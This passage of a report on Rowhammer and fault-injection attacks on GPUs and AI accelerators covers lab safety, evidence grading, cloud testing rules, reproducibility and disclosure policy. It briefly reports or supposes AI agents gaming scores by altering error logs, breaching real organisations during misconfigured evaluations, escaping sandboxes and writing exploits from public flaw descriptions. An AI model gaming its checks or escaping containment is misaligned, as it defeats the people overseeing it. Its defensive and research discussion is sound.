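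If a fault persists after the pulse, the arm may look normal between movements while the model in memory is still corrupt. Nobody should enter the workspace until the team has cut the motor power and reloaded the model. The team should also calculate the corrupted model's planned movements with the motors off and let the arm perform only those within safe limits.

### Checking the design with a sandbox framework

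A safe experiment can still produce weak evidence. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, published in June by researchers at Fujitsu, set out a way to judge what a test environment can prove. They grade the environment on 15 dimensions, which include these six:

- Fidelity is how closely the test matches the real conditions that matter.
- Controllability is how well researchers can vary those conditions.
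- Observability is how much of what happens they can record.
- Containment is how well the environment limits harm.
- Reproducibility is whether someone can run the experiment again.
- Governance covers approvals, risk assessments and other records of who decided what.

The grades are strong, moderate, weak and absent, and the framework treats unclear evidence as absent. Singh and colleagues combine them with a weakest-link rule:

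**strength of a claim = lowest grade among the dimensions it depends on**

One example is an attack detector tested on a small but real water-treatment plant. The test receives a strong grade on six dimensions, including containment and observability. But it is only weak evidence that the detector would protect a different plant, because it used one plant and a fixed set of attacks.

The table applies the framework to two possible claims from the Rowhammer study: that hammering caused the recorded errors on the tested cards, and that a cloud company can safely share cards of this model. The framework reserves a strong grade for measured and documented evidence, so the table shows the highest grades the design could earn if everything worked as planned.

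| Dimension | What the design provides | Errors on the tested cards | Safe sharing in a cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real cards and drivers, but no co-tenants or cloud workload | Strong | Weak |
| Controllability | Choice of memory areas, timing and ECC setting, with a closed driver | Moderate | Moderate |
| Observability | Memory comparisons, error logs and a control card, but no view inside the ECC circuits | Moderate | Moderate |
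| Containment | Firewall, logging machine and power switch outside the server | Strong | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Saved software and settings, but weak cells differ between cards | Moderate | Weak |
| Governance | Written approval, stop rules and disposal records | Strong | Moderate |

The study could therefore provide moderate evidence for the first claim but only weak evidence for the second. Better record-keeping would not strengthen the evidence for the second claim. The team would need to test more cards under realistic cloud workloads, preferably on a machine that a cloud company had retired.

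The weakest-link rule covers only the dimensions that a claim depends on, so it could pass a well-measured but dangerous experiment. A leak from the laboratory, for example, would be a serious failure but would not invalidate the bit-flip measurements. A review board should therefore make adequate containment a condition for starting, however strong the expected evidence is.

Singh and colleagues also consider attacks on the evidence. The main risk here is altered error records, so the server sends them straight to the logging machine. The framework also calls for proof that each control was working, so before every run the team should try to connect from the server to the internet and save a record of the firewall blocking the attempt.

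The paper that proposes the framework grades its own examples, without an independent panel. It also acknowledges that earlier work on the credibility of simulations rejected a single combined grade and kept the scores separate. A single grade can hide the difference between one minor weakness and several serious ones. The individual grades are probably more useful here, because they show the team what to improve before it buys any cards.

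### AI agents as experimenters

AI agents can already do some of this testing. SETH Lab, a hardware security group at Texas A&M University, held the finals of its *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* at the DAC 2026 chip-design conference in July. Contestants built agents that attack chip designs before manufacture. The targets ranged from code that describes what a circuit should do to netlists, which list a circuit's logic gates and connections.

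The agents looked for security flaws, inserted hardware trojans and tried to defeat obfuscation, which disguises a netlist to make it harder to copy. They worked through design tools and simulators, so the targets could not overheat, wear out or hurt anyone. The rules required finalists to use a live dashboard to show the agent's reasoning, tool use and successful attacks.

The judges scored attack success, autonomy, performance across different targets, the dashboard and innovation. Under the published criteria, agents earned no points for staying within their permitted scope. Those criteria may be reasonable for a simulator that can't reach other systems, but they would be a poor way to select an agent for a test bench with real hardware.

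Isolation can also fail: in July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

In the Rowhammer study, an agent rewarded for finding bit flips could improve its score by ignoring the limit on spare rows or changing the error log. Singh and colleagues include this kind of behaviour in their threat model, in which the system being tested tries to raise its score, hide unsafe actions or misuse its tools.

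The agent should therefore only propose experiments. A separate program would check each proposal against fixed limits before anything reached the card, and the agent would have no access to that program, the firewall, the power switch or the stored logs. A person would approve any test that could damage hardware, and no agent should control a pulse generator or robot while someone is within reach. Agents are most useful with software fault injectors, where they can try thousands of faults with little effort and people can then choose the few worth testing on a real card.

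## Limits on access and the difficulty of repeating results

Researchers outside the manufacturer can see and control only part of a commercial accelerator, and they often have just one or two units to work with. These limits affect which attacks they study and how easily others can check the results.

### What researchers cannot see or change

NVIDIA does not document its memory layout and hides physical addresses, which slows Rowhammer research. According to Lin and colleagues, GDDR6, HBM2e and HBM3 also had no open test platform in 2025, so independent researchers could not study these memories separately from the GPU.

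Signed firmware also prevents researchers from loading a modified version that records what the scheduler or ECC circuits do. Debug ports could reveal some of this, but manufacturers usually disable them or leave them undocumented. Kučerák and colleagues found no published debug interface for the Neural Compute Stick 2 and no documented way to read its firmware version, so another laboratory cannot confirm that its stick runs the same firmware.

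Other limits are physical or financial. GPU memory is soldered to the card or built into the processor's package, and one card can cost thousands of dollars. Most researchers can only rent the largest systems, including Google's data-centre TPUs. They cannot open a rented chip or attach a probe to it, and the provider decides which one they get.

Some of these limits also protect users. Signed firmware stops a malicious host from installing an altered version, and a closed debug port makes it harder for someone with an edge device to copy its model. Soldered memory is much harder to tap than the removable modules targeted in the TEE.fail attack. Hidden memory layouts protect less, and only temporarily. High prices mostly exclude researchers with small budgets. Manufacturers could remove some obstacles at little risk, for example by letting any user read the firmware version.

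### What customers may test on rented hardware

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure let customers run penetration tests on their own resources without asking first. Their published rules mostly concern software and network traffic and do not mention Rowhammer or side channels.

AWS bans "security assessments of AWS services themselves" and of any AWS infrastructure "that isn't on your AWS account". It is unclear whether a rented GPU counts as part of the customer's account or as AWS's own infrastructure. The March 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* policy banned assessments of AWS infrastructure without the exception for the customer's own account. That version allowed a tool to crash a program on the customer's own machine, but banned demonstrating a denial of service "in ANY other manner, actual or simulated". A hammering test that forced a GPU to reset could have broken that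 rule even if nobody else was using the card. Customers were also liable for damage to AWS, which could include worn-out memory.

Google's wording is the most restrictive. Its acceptable use policy forbids customers "to test or reverse-engineer the Services in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities", unless their contract expressly permits it. They also may not interfere with "the equipment used to provide the Services". Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* allows penetration tests without notifying Google if they "only affect your projects". A customer can therefore test their own software on a Google machine, but would probably need permission to test the machine's GPU.

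Microsoft is more open to tests of isolation. It encourages customers to create several test accounts and check whether one can reach another. They may also try to break out of shared containers in services such as Azure Functions, provided they stop immediately and report it if they succeed. Microsoft bans denial-of-service testing and access to other people's data, and its examples of such data include "model architectures, model weights". It tells Azure customers that its rules do not list every permitted technique, so testers should check the list of prohibited activities. Hardware attacks are not on that list, but a test that damaged a card would break the ban on damaging property without the owner's written consent.

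| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed without approval | Tests of the customer's own resources | Tests of the customer's own projects | Tests of the customer's own resources, including some attempts to escape from shared containers |
| Denial of service | Banned, apart from approved simulations of network floods | Customers may not disrupt services or equipment | Banned, apart from simulations through approved partners |
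| Other customers | No unauthorised access or monitoring | Tests must not affect them | No access without explicit permission |
| Hardware attacks | Physical attacks on data centres are out of scope; others not named | Not named, but customers may not interfere with equipment | Not named, but customers may not damage property |

Under these rules, a researcher could probably rent a whole GPU from Microsoft and measure timing leaks between two of their own programs. It is unclear whether AWS allows the same test, and Google Cloud would probably require permission. Anyone who wants to run a Rowhammer test on a rented GPU should get written permission from the company that owns it. All three providers forbid spying on other customers.

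The rules also make it hard to measure how common a flaw is. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* policy requires researchers to report a problem within 72 hours and to go no further than necessary to demonstrate it. Microsoft bans any use of a flaw beyond an initial proof of concept. These restrictions protect customers, but they would normally end a Rowhammer study at the first bit flip, and measuring how common flips are requires further testing. GPUHammer's test of four memory banks took about 120 hours per card.

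Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt a test that follows its rules. An interruption could ruin a long run of measurements, whereas a tester can restart a network scan.

### Licences, legal protection and rewards

Contracts can restrict research even when a test harms nobody. The AWS Customer Agreement, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, forbids customers to "reverse engineer, disassemble, or decompile the Services or AWS Content" or obtain the source code in other ways. Timing memory reads to find a card's layout doesn't produce source code, so this clause may not cover it. Google's ban is broader because it covers any reverse engineering meant to find vulnerabilities.

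Licences for drivers and compilers often contain similar clauses, and legal exceptions for security research vary between countries. A team that plans to modify a driver, as the GPUBreach researchers did, should first check whether the licence allows it.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. AWS offers one for good-faith research, even when researchers bypass technical protections on applications the policy covers. The safe harbour does not cover monitoring other customers or causing a denial of service.

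AWS's rules on security research are hard to reconcile. Its testing guidance bans security assessments of AWS services, while its reporting policy authorises good-faith research into them. AWS states that the reporting policy's terms "will prevail" if the two conflict, but that policy also requires researchers to follow all their other agreements with AWS. AWS strongly encourages researchers to discuss their methods with its security team before they start, and anyone planning a hardware test should do so.

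A cloud company's promise does not bind other companies. AWS warns that it can't authorise research on third-party infrastructure, and NVIDIA could object to work on its driver even on a machine rented from AWS.

Microsoft pays bounties for flaws in areas it specifies and has its own legal safe harbour for bounty research. Google directs reports to its Vulnerability Reward Program. These programmes reward researchers after they find a flaw, but their published terms do not include test hardware. AWS comes closest, offering "guidance or operational support" before a test begins. For a university laboratory, a few retired cards or written permission to hammer a dedicated server could be more useful than a bounty.

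### How access shapes the evidence

Researchers mostly study hardware they can afford. On the GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues explain that they tested only a few GPUs because the memory is soldered in place and cards can cost thousands of dollars. CPU researchers can test 20 memory modules by swapping them in one computer, but GPU researchers would need 20 cards. The GDDRHammer team tested 25 cards, but the A6000 is the only model that appears in all five papers on hammering NVIDIA cards.

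Rental settings also limit what a team can learn. They prevented the GPUThor researchers from testing ECC on three of their four main cards. Lin and colleagues note, however, that AWS and Google let customers turn ECC off. Two teams renting the same GPU model from different providers may therefore be unable to run the same experiment.

Researchers who study physical attacks favour small, cheap devices even more strongly, so the lack of reported physical faults on data-centre cards is mostly due to a lack of tests.

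### What a null result means

If none of the tested cards shows a flaw, some cards of that model may still have it. Suppose a share p of all cards is vulnerable and a team tests n cards chosen at random. The chance that none of them is vulnerable is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make this chance 5%:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

This assumes the test always works on a vulnerable card. If it works only half the time, the limit doubles, up to a maximum of 100%.

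| Cards tested, with no flaw found | Share that could be vulnerable if the test always works | Share that could be vulnerable if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% |
| 59 | 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

Finding no flaw in one card shows almost nothing about other cards of the same model. Lowering the upper limit on the share of flawed cards to 5% would require testing 59 cards, which would cost $236,000 at $4,000 each, and more if the test sometimes missed the flaw. The cards must also be a random sample. Ten cards from one delivery may all contain memory from the same batch, and would then provide less evidence than ten bought separately.

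A card can also be vulnerable even if a test finds no bit flips on it. GPUHammer's method found 19 flips on an RTX A4500 in 96 hours of hammering. If flips occurred at a steady rate, a one-hour test would have found none about 82% of the time. GPUThor later produced 18,756 flips on that card.

Testing only part of the memory causes a similar problem. If hammering four banks produces no flips, the true average could still be as high as 0.75 flips per bank, at 95% confidence. A card with 384 banks, like the A6000, could then have up to 288 flips elsewhere. GPUHammer found no flips on the A100 or the laptop RTX 3080, but it tested only four banks on one card of each model. These results do not rule out flips in the rest of the tested cards, and they are weak evidence that other cards of those models are safe.

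A positive result is more informative because one working attack proves that the flaw exists, but it is weak evidence of how common the flaw is. If the only card tested is vulnerable, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of vulnerable cards is 5%.

Repeating a test on one device does not show how much results vary between devices. The Neural Compute Stick study recorded 79 collapses in 256 trials with ResNet-50 running. This puts the collapse rate for that stick, at that spot and setting, between about 25% and 37%. The rate for another stick could be well outside that range.

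### Why the same test can give different answers

Nobody appears to have published the share of hardware attacks on accelerators that independent teams have managed to repeat. There are only a few comparisons of individual results.

GPUHammer's method found eight bit flips across four banks of the A6000, with about 30 hours of hammering per bank. When the Toronto group used the same method in its GPUThor study, it found 22 flips across four banks, with 24 hours per bank. This supported the main finding, but the count was almost three times as high. If flips occur independently, chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The second experiment may have used a different card, different banks or a different temperature.

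Fault injection on the Neural Compute Stick has also been partly replicated. Kučerák and colleagues cite a two-page paper from 2025 in which Bhasin and colleagues caused errors on this type of stick with several pulses in a row. Kučerák and colleagues later caused errors with single pulses and in larger networks. This supports the general finding that pulses can cause errors on the stick, but the experiments differed too much to compare their success rates.

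Results can vary for several reasons:

| Source of variation | Why it matters | How to control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory maker and batch | The GPUHammer team suggests that this may explain why some cards showed no flips | Test several cards and identify their memory chips |
| Temperature | A hot device may slow itself down, and memory cells lose charge faster when warm | Keep cooling constant and record the temperature |
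| Age and earlier tests | With ECC on, a card may replace the rows in which a test caused errors | Record row replacements before and after |
| Driver and other software | An update can change where data goes in memory or how the device schedules work | Keep the versions fixed and report them |
| Probe position | Moving the coil slightly can change the result | Use a positioning stage and calibrate each probe |
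| Day of measurement | Small changes in the set-up can accumulate unnoticed | Repeat the test and its baseline on different days |

Row replacement makes results especially hard to repeat because the experiment changes the card. If a team hammers with ECC on and then lends the card to another laboratory, the second team may find fewer errors because the card no longer uses its weakest rows.

Kučerák and colleagues controlled for many of these effects. In early tests, the stick slowed when it got hot, and its fault rate varied noticeably. They therefore ran a fan at constant power, though they did not record the room temperature. They measured the networks' normal accuracy each day on the same 512 images used in the attack and found no significant drift. Before each pulse, they checked that the stick labelled a reference image correctly. They also reloaded the model after every trial so that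 damage from one pulse could not affect the next result.

They then repeated one test on two days, with 64 trials each day. On each day, the model collapsed ten times and the device failed once. Accuracy was normal in 53 trials on the first day and 52 on the second. This is reassuring, but 64 trials a day could easily miss a change in the collapse rate of less than about 13 percentage points. The team had also chosen a setting that caused faults reliably, and results varied more from day to day near the weakest settings that caused faults.

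Software settings also made a large difference. In a separate test with ResNet-50, the team had the stick process several overlapping requests instead of one image at a time, and the share of pulses that made the device fail rose from about 25% to 48%. A laboratory that copied the physical set-up exactly but used the other software mode would get a very different result.

The scoring method can also change the apparent outcome. The study counted a trial as normal if accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the baseline. One wrong label changes accuracy by 0.2 points with 512 images but by 1.6 points with 64, which is enough to move the trial into another category. When the team used 64 or 128 images, this rule reduced the number of "normal" trials to zero, while the rates of collapse and device failure stayed about the same.

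The main control missing from the study was an equally long run without pulses. If 256 trials without pulses had produced no collapses, the 95% upper limit on the rate of spontaneous collapse would have been about 1.2%, far below the rates recorded with pulses.

### Why a trained classifier may fail on another device

In many side-channel attacks, the attacker trains a classifier on recordings from their own device, then uses it on the victim's device. Two chips of the same model differ slightly in their transistors, voltage regulators and cooling. The classifier may learn traits specific to the attacker's device along with the signal the attack relies on.

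Suppose the attacker's card draws 95 watts when it runs a small model and 105 watts when it runs a large one. A simple classifier trained on that card learns to label any reading above 100 watts as the large model. If the victim's card always draws 8 watts more, the readings are 103 and 113 watts, and the classifier labels both models as large. Its accuracy drops from perfect to no better than guessing, even though the two models still differ by 10 watts.

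Subtracting each card's idle power would correct this error, but some differences between devices are not constant. A probe in a slightly different place picks up a different mixture of signals, and a changing clock speed stretches or compresses the recording. Training on several devices helps the classifier ignore such differences.

Researchers can easily overlook this problem if they randomly split recordings from one device into training and test sets. Both sets then come from the same chip and probe position, and often from the same day. The 97.2% accuracy in the Raspberry Pi study came from such a split, so accuracy on another Raspberry Pi could be much lower. The website classifier in *Hot Pixels* reached only 27% accuracy, but it was tested on a second Mac, so its result is better evidence of what an attacker could do to someone else's computer.

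Correlation analysis, which Kraken used to recover weights, is less affected by this problem because it compares guesses with recordings from the victim's own device. The attacker still has to place the probe well and find the right moment in each recording.

### Artifact evaluation without the hardware

Many security conferences invite researchers whose papers have been accepted to submit their code and data for artifact evaluation. A committee of volunteers checks whether the files are available, the code runs and it reproduces the main results. The paper can earn a separate badge for each check it passes.

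Reviewers can readily repeat results from software that runs on an ordinary computer, but few own an A6000 or a magnetic-pulse generator. Even the right card might have weak memory cells in different places, or none that the code can find. Repeating GPUHammer's full test on one card would take five days of continuous hammering. Authors may also withhold part of the code for safety reasons.

Reviewers can still reanalyse the authors' recorded data, which can reveal mistakes in the calculations but not faults in the equipment or bad recordings. They can also run the code remotely on the authors' machine, which shows that the attack works on that card but not whether it works on another. Testing that requires separate hardware, and a badge for reproduced results does not necessarily mean that anyone used it. It would help if each badge listed the device the reviewers used.

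The GPUHammer code is public, so others can at least try to repeat the results. Lin and colleagues encourage them to test more cards with it.

### Remote rigs, shared traces and maintained code

Remote rigs could give more people access to rare equipment. A laboratory would keep several cards or a pulse generator on an isolated bench, and approved researchers would submit tests through a controlled interface. Public testbeds such as SPHERE already offer remote access and let conference committees check results. A hammering or pulse service would also need staff to replace worn parts and supervise risky runs. It should have several devices of each model, because a result that everyone repeated on the same card might apply only to that card.

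Shared traces would let researchers compare analysis methods without buying a probe. The collection should cover several devices and days, with at least one device kept out of the training data. Storage is a practical problem, since the Raspberry Pi study's 1.4 trillion samples would take about 2.8 terabytes at two bytes each. Traces from real users could expose their prompts, so the recordings should use public models and invented text.

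Code also needs maintenance after publication. GPUHammer's memory map depends on the driver putting large allocations in the same place each time, which a later driver might not do. The 2026 Neural Compute Stick study used a 2022 version of Intel's software. Saving the operating system, driver and libraries together would help others run the original experiment, if the licences allow sharing. The saved version should stay on an isolated machine because it will not receive security updates. Someone should also run the code on newer software occasionally and record whether it still works. Universities and funders rarely reward this work, so conferences could encourage it by publishing short reports of successful and failed repeats.

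### What a paper should report

- The exact device models, the number of each and where they came from, with the memory maker and any earlier stress tests if known.
- The driver, firmware and software versions, the ECC setting, and any version that the team could not read.
- Every device tested, including those that showed no effect, with the time spent and the amount of memory covered.
- The dates and temperatures of the tests, and the results of control runs without an attack.
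- For physical attacks, how accurately the team could position the probe and time each pulse.
- For trained classifiers, whether the test recordings came from a device that was absent from the training data.
- Counts as well as percentages, and an upper limit for every null result.
- Whether anyone repeated the result, and whether they used the same device or another one.

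## Disclosure and control of findings that could be misused

Coordinated disclosure means telling a vendor about a flaw first and publishing it after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The vendor uses the delay to prepare a fix before attackers learn how the flaw works. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, so that users have time to install the patch.

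This arrangement works less well for hardware because the vendor often has no complete fix to release. NVIDIA could change its driver to block some of the steps in GPUBreach, but no driver update can stop a memory cell from losing charge. OSG warned its members in August 2026 that a new driver alone would not fully protect them from GPUThor. Unlike a software attack, which becomes less useful as people install the patch, an attack on memory chips can keep working until owners replace their cards.

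Several companies also share responsibility for one flaw. Memory manufacturers make the GDDR6 chips, NVIDIA writes the driver, and a cloud company decides whether to enable ECC and whether customers share cards. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS about GPUThor, but they don't mention telling any memory manufacturer or smaller cloud company. OSG's warning to research centres is dated 25 August, the same day as the paper. Telling more organisations earlier would protect more users, but every extra recipient could leak the details.

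The workaround may be expensive too. Enabling ECC can slow a card by up to 10%, so an operator with 1,000 fully used cards might need 111 more to do the same work. Giving each customer a whole card would cost even more, and The Next Web points out that this conflicts with renting out shared GPUs by the hour.

### Four disclosures to NVIDIA

| Attack | NVIDIA told | Public | Delay | NVIDIA's response | Attack code |
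|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | July 2025 | About 6 months | Confirmed the flaw and recommended ECC | Released |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 | About 5 months | Said it might update its notice | Held back at first, for release with the conference talk |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 118 days | Recommended ECC, the IOMMU, monitoring and a review of GPU sharing | Held back, with release planned for 15 November 2026 |
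| FATCAT | 9 October 2026 | November 2026 | About a month | Acknowledged the report on 19 October | Released with the preprint |

All three Rowhammer embargoes lasted longer than Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but none ended with a fix for the memory. For GPUThor, NVIDIA asked the researchers to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. According to The Next Web, the notice came out on 21 August, which gave administrators four days to change their settings before the paper appeared.

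FATCAT had the shortest delay between report and preprint. Horvath and colleagues cite a web page they visited on 6 November, so the delay was at least four weeks. They mention no fix or agreed embargo. They released the source code for their language-model and robot experiments and videos of the attacks. A short delay is easier to defend for FATCAT than for Rowhammer, because the attacker needs physical access to the device.

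The GPUHammer code includes Lin and colleagues' tools for working out how GDDR6 memory is laid out, and they describe the attack code as extensible to other GPUs. They were more cautious with GPUBreach. heise's *GPUBreach* (2026) reported that the links to the paper and code did not work yet because the team planned to activate them at its conference presentation. For GPUThor, the team published the paper 82 days before it planned to release the code.

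The Toronto group also told the large cloud companies about all three of its attacks. Accounts differ slightly on when the companies heard about GPUBreach. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* says the group told NVIDIA, Google, AWS and Microsoft on 11 November, while CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA heard before the cloud companies.

Google paid the team $600 for GPUBreach, the only reported payment for any of the four attacks. The amount is weak evidence of how serious Google considered the flaw, because bounty programmes usually pay most for flaws in the company's own products, and this one was in NVIDIA's driver and another company's memory. CyberInsider took the award as a sign that Google recognised how serious the flaw was. heise concluded the opposite, because Google has paid up to $43,000 for a serious flaw in Chrome.

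NVIDIA has two reporting programmes on the bug-bounty platform Intigriti: a disclosure programme that pays nothing, and a public bounty programme that pays between $150 and $15,000, depending on the product tier and the severity of the flaw. Even the maximum would cover only three cards at $4,000 each, so a bounty is unlikely to pay for a large hardware study.

GPUThor also has no CVE number, so the many security scanners that search for these numbers could miss a vulnerable card. Administrators instead depend on notices, news reports and messages such as IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a 2025 post to a research-computing mailing list about the GPUHammer notice. By contrast, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's software for dividing a GPU among virtual machines. The flaw let one virtual machine read measurements for the whole GPU, which other customers' work could influence.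 The entry lists the affected driver versions, so an administrator can check for them automatically.

### Ways to limit misuse

Ethics review at conferences discourages experiments that harm other people. USENIX Security, which published GPUHammer, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, and reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. But this review usually happens after the experiment. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers withdrew a paper that another leading security conference had already accepted, following protests over deliberately flawed code they had sent to Linux developers. University ethics boards review plans in advance, but they mainly protect human subjects and may not examine a test that damages only a graphics card. Review also takes time, and reviewers need enough hardware knowledge to recognise a dangerous result.

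An embargo keeps the details from most attackers while vendors prepare, but users remain exposed without knowing it. During GPUThor's 118-day embargo, owners who had followed NVIDIA's advice could reasonably believe that ECC protected them. Embargoes can also fail. The one on Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws, ended about a week early in January 2018 after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux.

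Researchers can also publish a paper while delaying the code or leaving out part of it. This stops people who can run an attack program but cannot write one, though it also prevents other laboratories from checking the result or testing more cards. Withholding code achieves less when similar code is already public. The GPUHammer and GDDRHammer teams have both released their code, so a skilled attacker could start from a working program and add the improvements described in the GPUThor paper.

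With access by request, researchers check who is asking and share the code under agreed conditions. This can exclude anonymous attackers while still allowing independent tests. However, someone has to answer requests for years, and well-known universities may get approval more easily than small companies or independent researchers. If a single copy leaks, the researchers can no longer control who has the code.

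A restricted laboratory keeps the code on its own machines and lets approved visitors run experiments there. This option protects best against copying, and suits code for a complete host takeover or a list of weak cells in cards that remain in use. It is also the most expensive, because the laboratory needs secure equipment and staff. Visitors can confirm that the attack works on the laboratory's cards, but they cannot take the code home and test a different model.

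Publishing a defence before the attack gives users time to protect themselves. For FATCAT, researchers could first release a program that regularly checks a model's weights in memory. Horvath and colleagues suggest running such checks while the device is idle, or checking only the layers most important for safety. However, a defence can reveal the flaw it addresses, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works until they know the attack. Researchers who delay publishing the attack may also lose credit to a team that publishes first.

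### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

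The reporting duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. A laboratory demonstration does not count, so none of the four research attacks would by itself have triggered a report. The Act's broader requirements, including a policy on coordinated disclosure, take effect in December 2027. Until then, the duty does little to speed up the response to a hardware flaw that only researchers have exploited.

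Export controls can affect researchers directly. The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate controls on sensitive goods and technology. Since 2013, the arrangement's lists have covered tools that create, control or deliver "intrusion software", roughly software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how it runs. The lists also cover technology for developing such software. Researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign vendor, and in 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

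The exemption should let a Canadian university send the details of a GPU attack to NVIDIA in the United States. The controls also generally do not cover material that anyone can obtain freely. Access by request may fit neither case, because a team that privately sends a complete takeover tool to a foreign laboratory is not publishing it and may not be reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it. Whether the team needs a licence depends on the tool, the recipient and national law. A program that only counts bit flips is less likely to be a controlled tool than one that takes over the host.

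US copyright law prohibits people from bypassing technical locks on software, which could include the protection on a GPU's firmware. An exemption allows this for good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or with permission from the system's owner or operator. The Library of Congress reviews these exemptions every three years and renewed this one in 2024. It rejected a proposed exemption for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

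The security exemption covers bypassing a lock but generally does not cover distributing tools for doing so. A researcher could therefore be allowed to unlock a card's firmware and publish the findings, yet risk legal trouble by releasing the unlocking program. The exemption also does not override computer-crime laws or a contract with a cloud company.

Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a remedy, unless the authorities have assessed the case. They also may not publish tools designed to exploit flaws or give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor.

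These rules prevent some careless releases, but they may also give the state early knowledge of flaws it could exploit. Cary and Del Rosso, in the Atlantic Council report *Sleight of Hand* (2023), traced how reports to the ministry reach organisations connected to China's intelligence services. For hardware flaws, a researcher might have to stay silent until the vendor replaced the chip if the authorities did not accept a workaround as a remedy.

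### Can AI write the attack from the paper?

The Next Web suggests that people usually count the time until real attacks from the release of the code, not the paper. That assumes the code is hard to write. If an AI system can write it from a detailed description, withholding the code gives defenders less extra time.

For software, AI can already shorten this step. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent based on GPT-4 that exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, and 7% without them. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced working exploits for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies, so current success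 rates are probably higher.

There is much less evidence about hardware. The agents in the Texas A&M competition attacked chip designs through simulators. No one appears to have published a test in which an AI system read a paper about an accelerator attack and reproduced it on a real chip. The Next Web argues that GPUThor could give an AI agent an easier way out of a sandbox, and cites recent escapes by agents from OpenAI and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, but it acknowledges that neither escape needed a hardware flaw.

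AI can speed up only part of a hardware attack. An AI system could help write a hammering program, adapt it to a new driver and build the final takeover, but the search for weak cells cannot run faster than the memory allows. With ECC on, an attacker using GPUThor would still need days to find those cells, and someone copying FATCAT would still have to buy and position the equipment.

These delays give little protection when ECC is off, because GPUThor then needs only about a minute. Most of the remaining work is programming, so AI could shorten the preparation considerably. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system the paper but not the code, letting it propose tests on an isolated card, and comparing its progress with that of human experts. The result would help researchers decide how long to withhold code.

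### Should researchers publish attacks that have no fix?

The strongest reason to publish is that users can often reduce the risk even if the vendor cannot remove the flaw. A cloud company can change its settings and sharing rules. A person with their own workstation can avoid running unfamiliar GPU programs, though few people would do so without knowing why. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the GPUBreach researchers, warns in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* that even a downloaded game or AI model could start the attack.

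Publication can also correct advice that is too reassuring. In a July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA said researchers had shown that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem". After GPUThor, that advice was no longer enough. NVIDIA might have changed it after a private report, but customers would have had less reason to accept the burden of following the new advice, and outsiders could not have checked the claim.

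However, public pressure has not yet led to every available fix. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that no patch was being deployed for GPUThor, although the GPUBreach paper proposes driver changes that would not need new memory chips.

The case against publishing full details is that they save attackers work. Within nine months of GPUHammer's publication, two other teams had announced attacks that took over GPU page tables, and at least one of these, GDDRHammer, built directly on GPUHammer. Criminals could use the same published work, and owners of older cards could remain vulnerable for as long as they keep them.

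CyberInsider reported that desktops and laptops had no comprehensive protection against GPUBreach, partly because most consumer GPUs lack system-level ECC. A detailed paper on the attack helps the owners of these machines much less than it helps a cloud company with a security team.

Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, notes that nobody has reported the use of Rowhammer in real attacks, despite more than a decade of publications. Attackers may have easier methods, such as stolen passwords and ordinary software flaws. An attack could also go unnoticed, because it can look like a failing chip. The lack of reports suggests that publication has not caused widespread harm, but it is weaker evidence about future attacks as the technique becomes faster.

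The two sides disagree more about releasing working code than about warning users. Owners don't need the code to act on the list of affected cards, the conditions for the attack and the recommended settings. But finding out whether a different card is vulnerable requires hammering its memory, and a program that does this would contain much of what an attacker needs. NVIDIA could reduce this problem by including a Rowhammer test in its own diagnostic software, although skilled attackers might still extract the method.

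For attacks like GPUThor, researchers should publish the affected cards, error rates and protective settings after giving the vendor a fixed period to prepare its notice. Subject to export rules, they could share the hammering code first with laboratories that will test other cards, and withhold the host takeover exploit while NVIDIA changes its driver. They should also set a final release date at the start, so that NVIDIA cannot delay publication indefinitely by leaving the driver unchanged.
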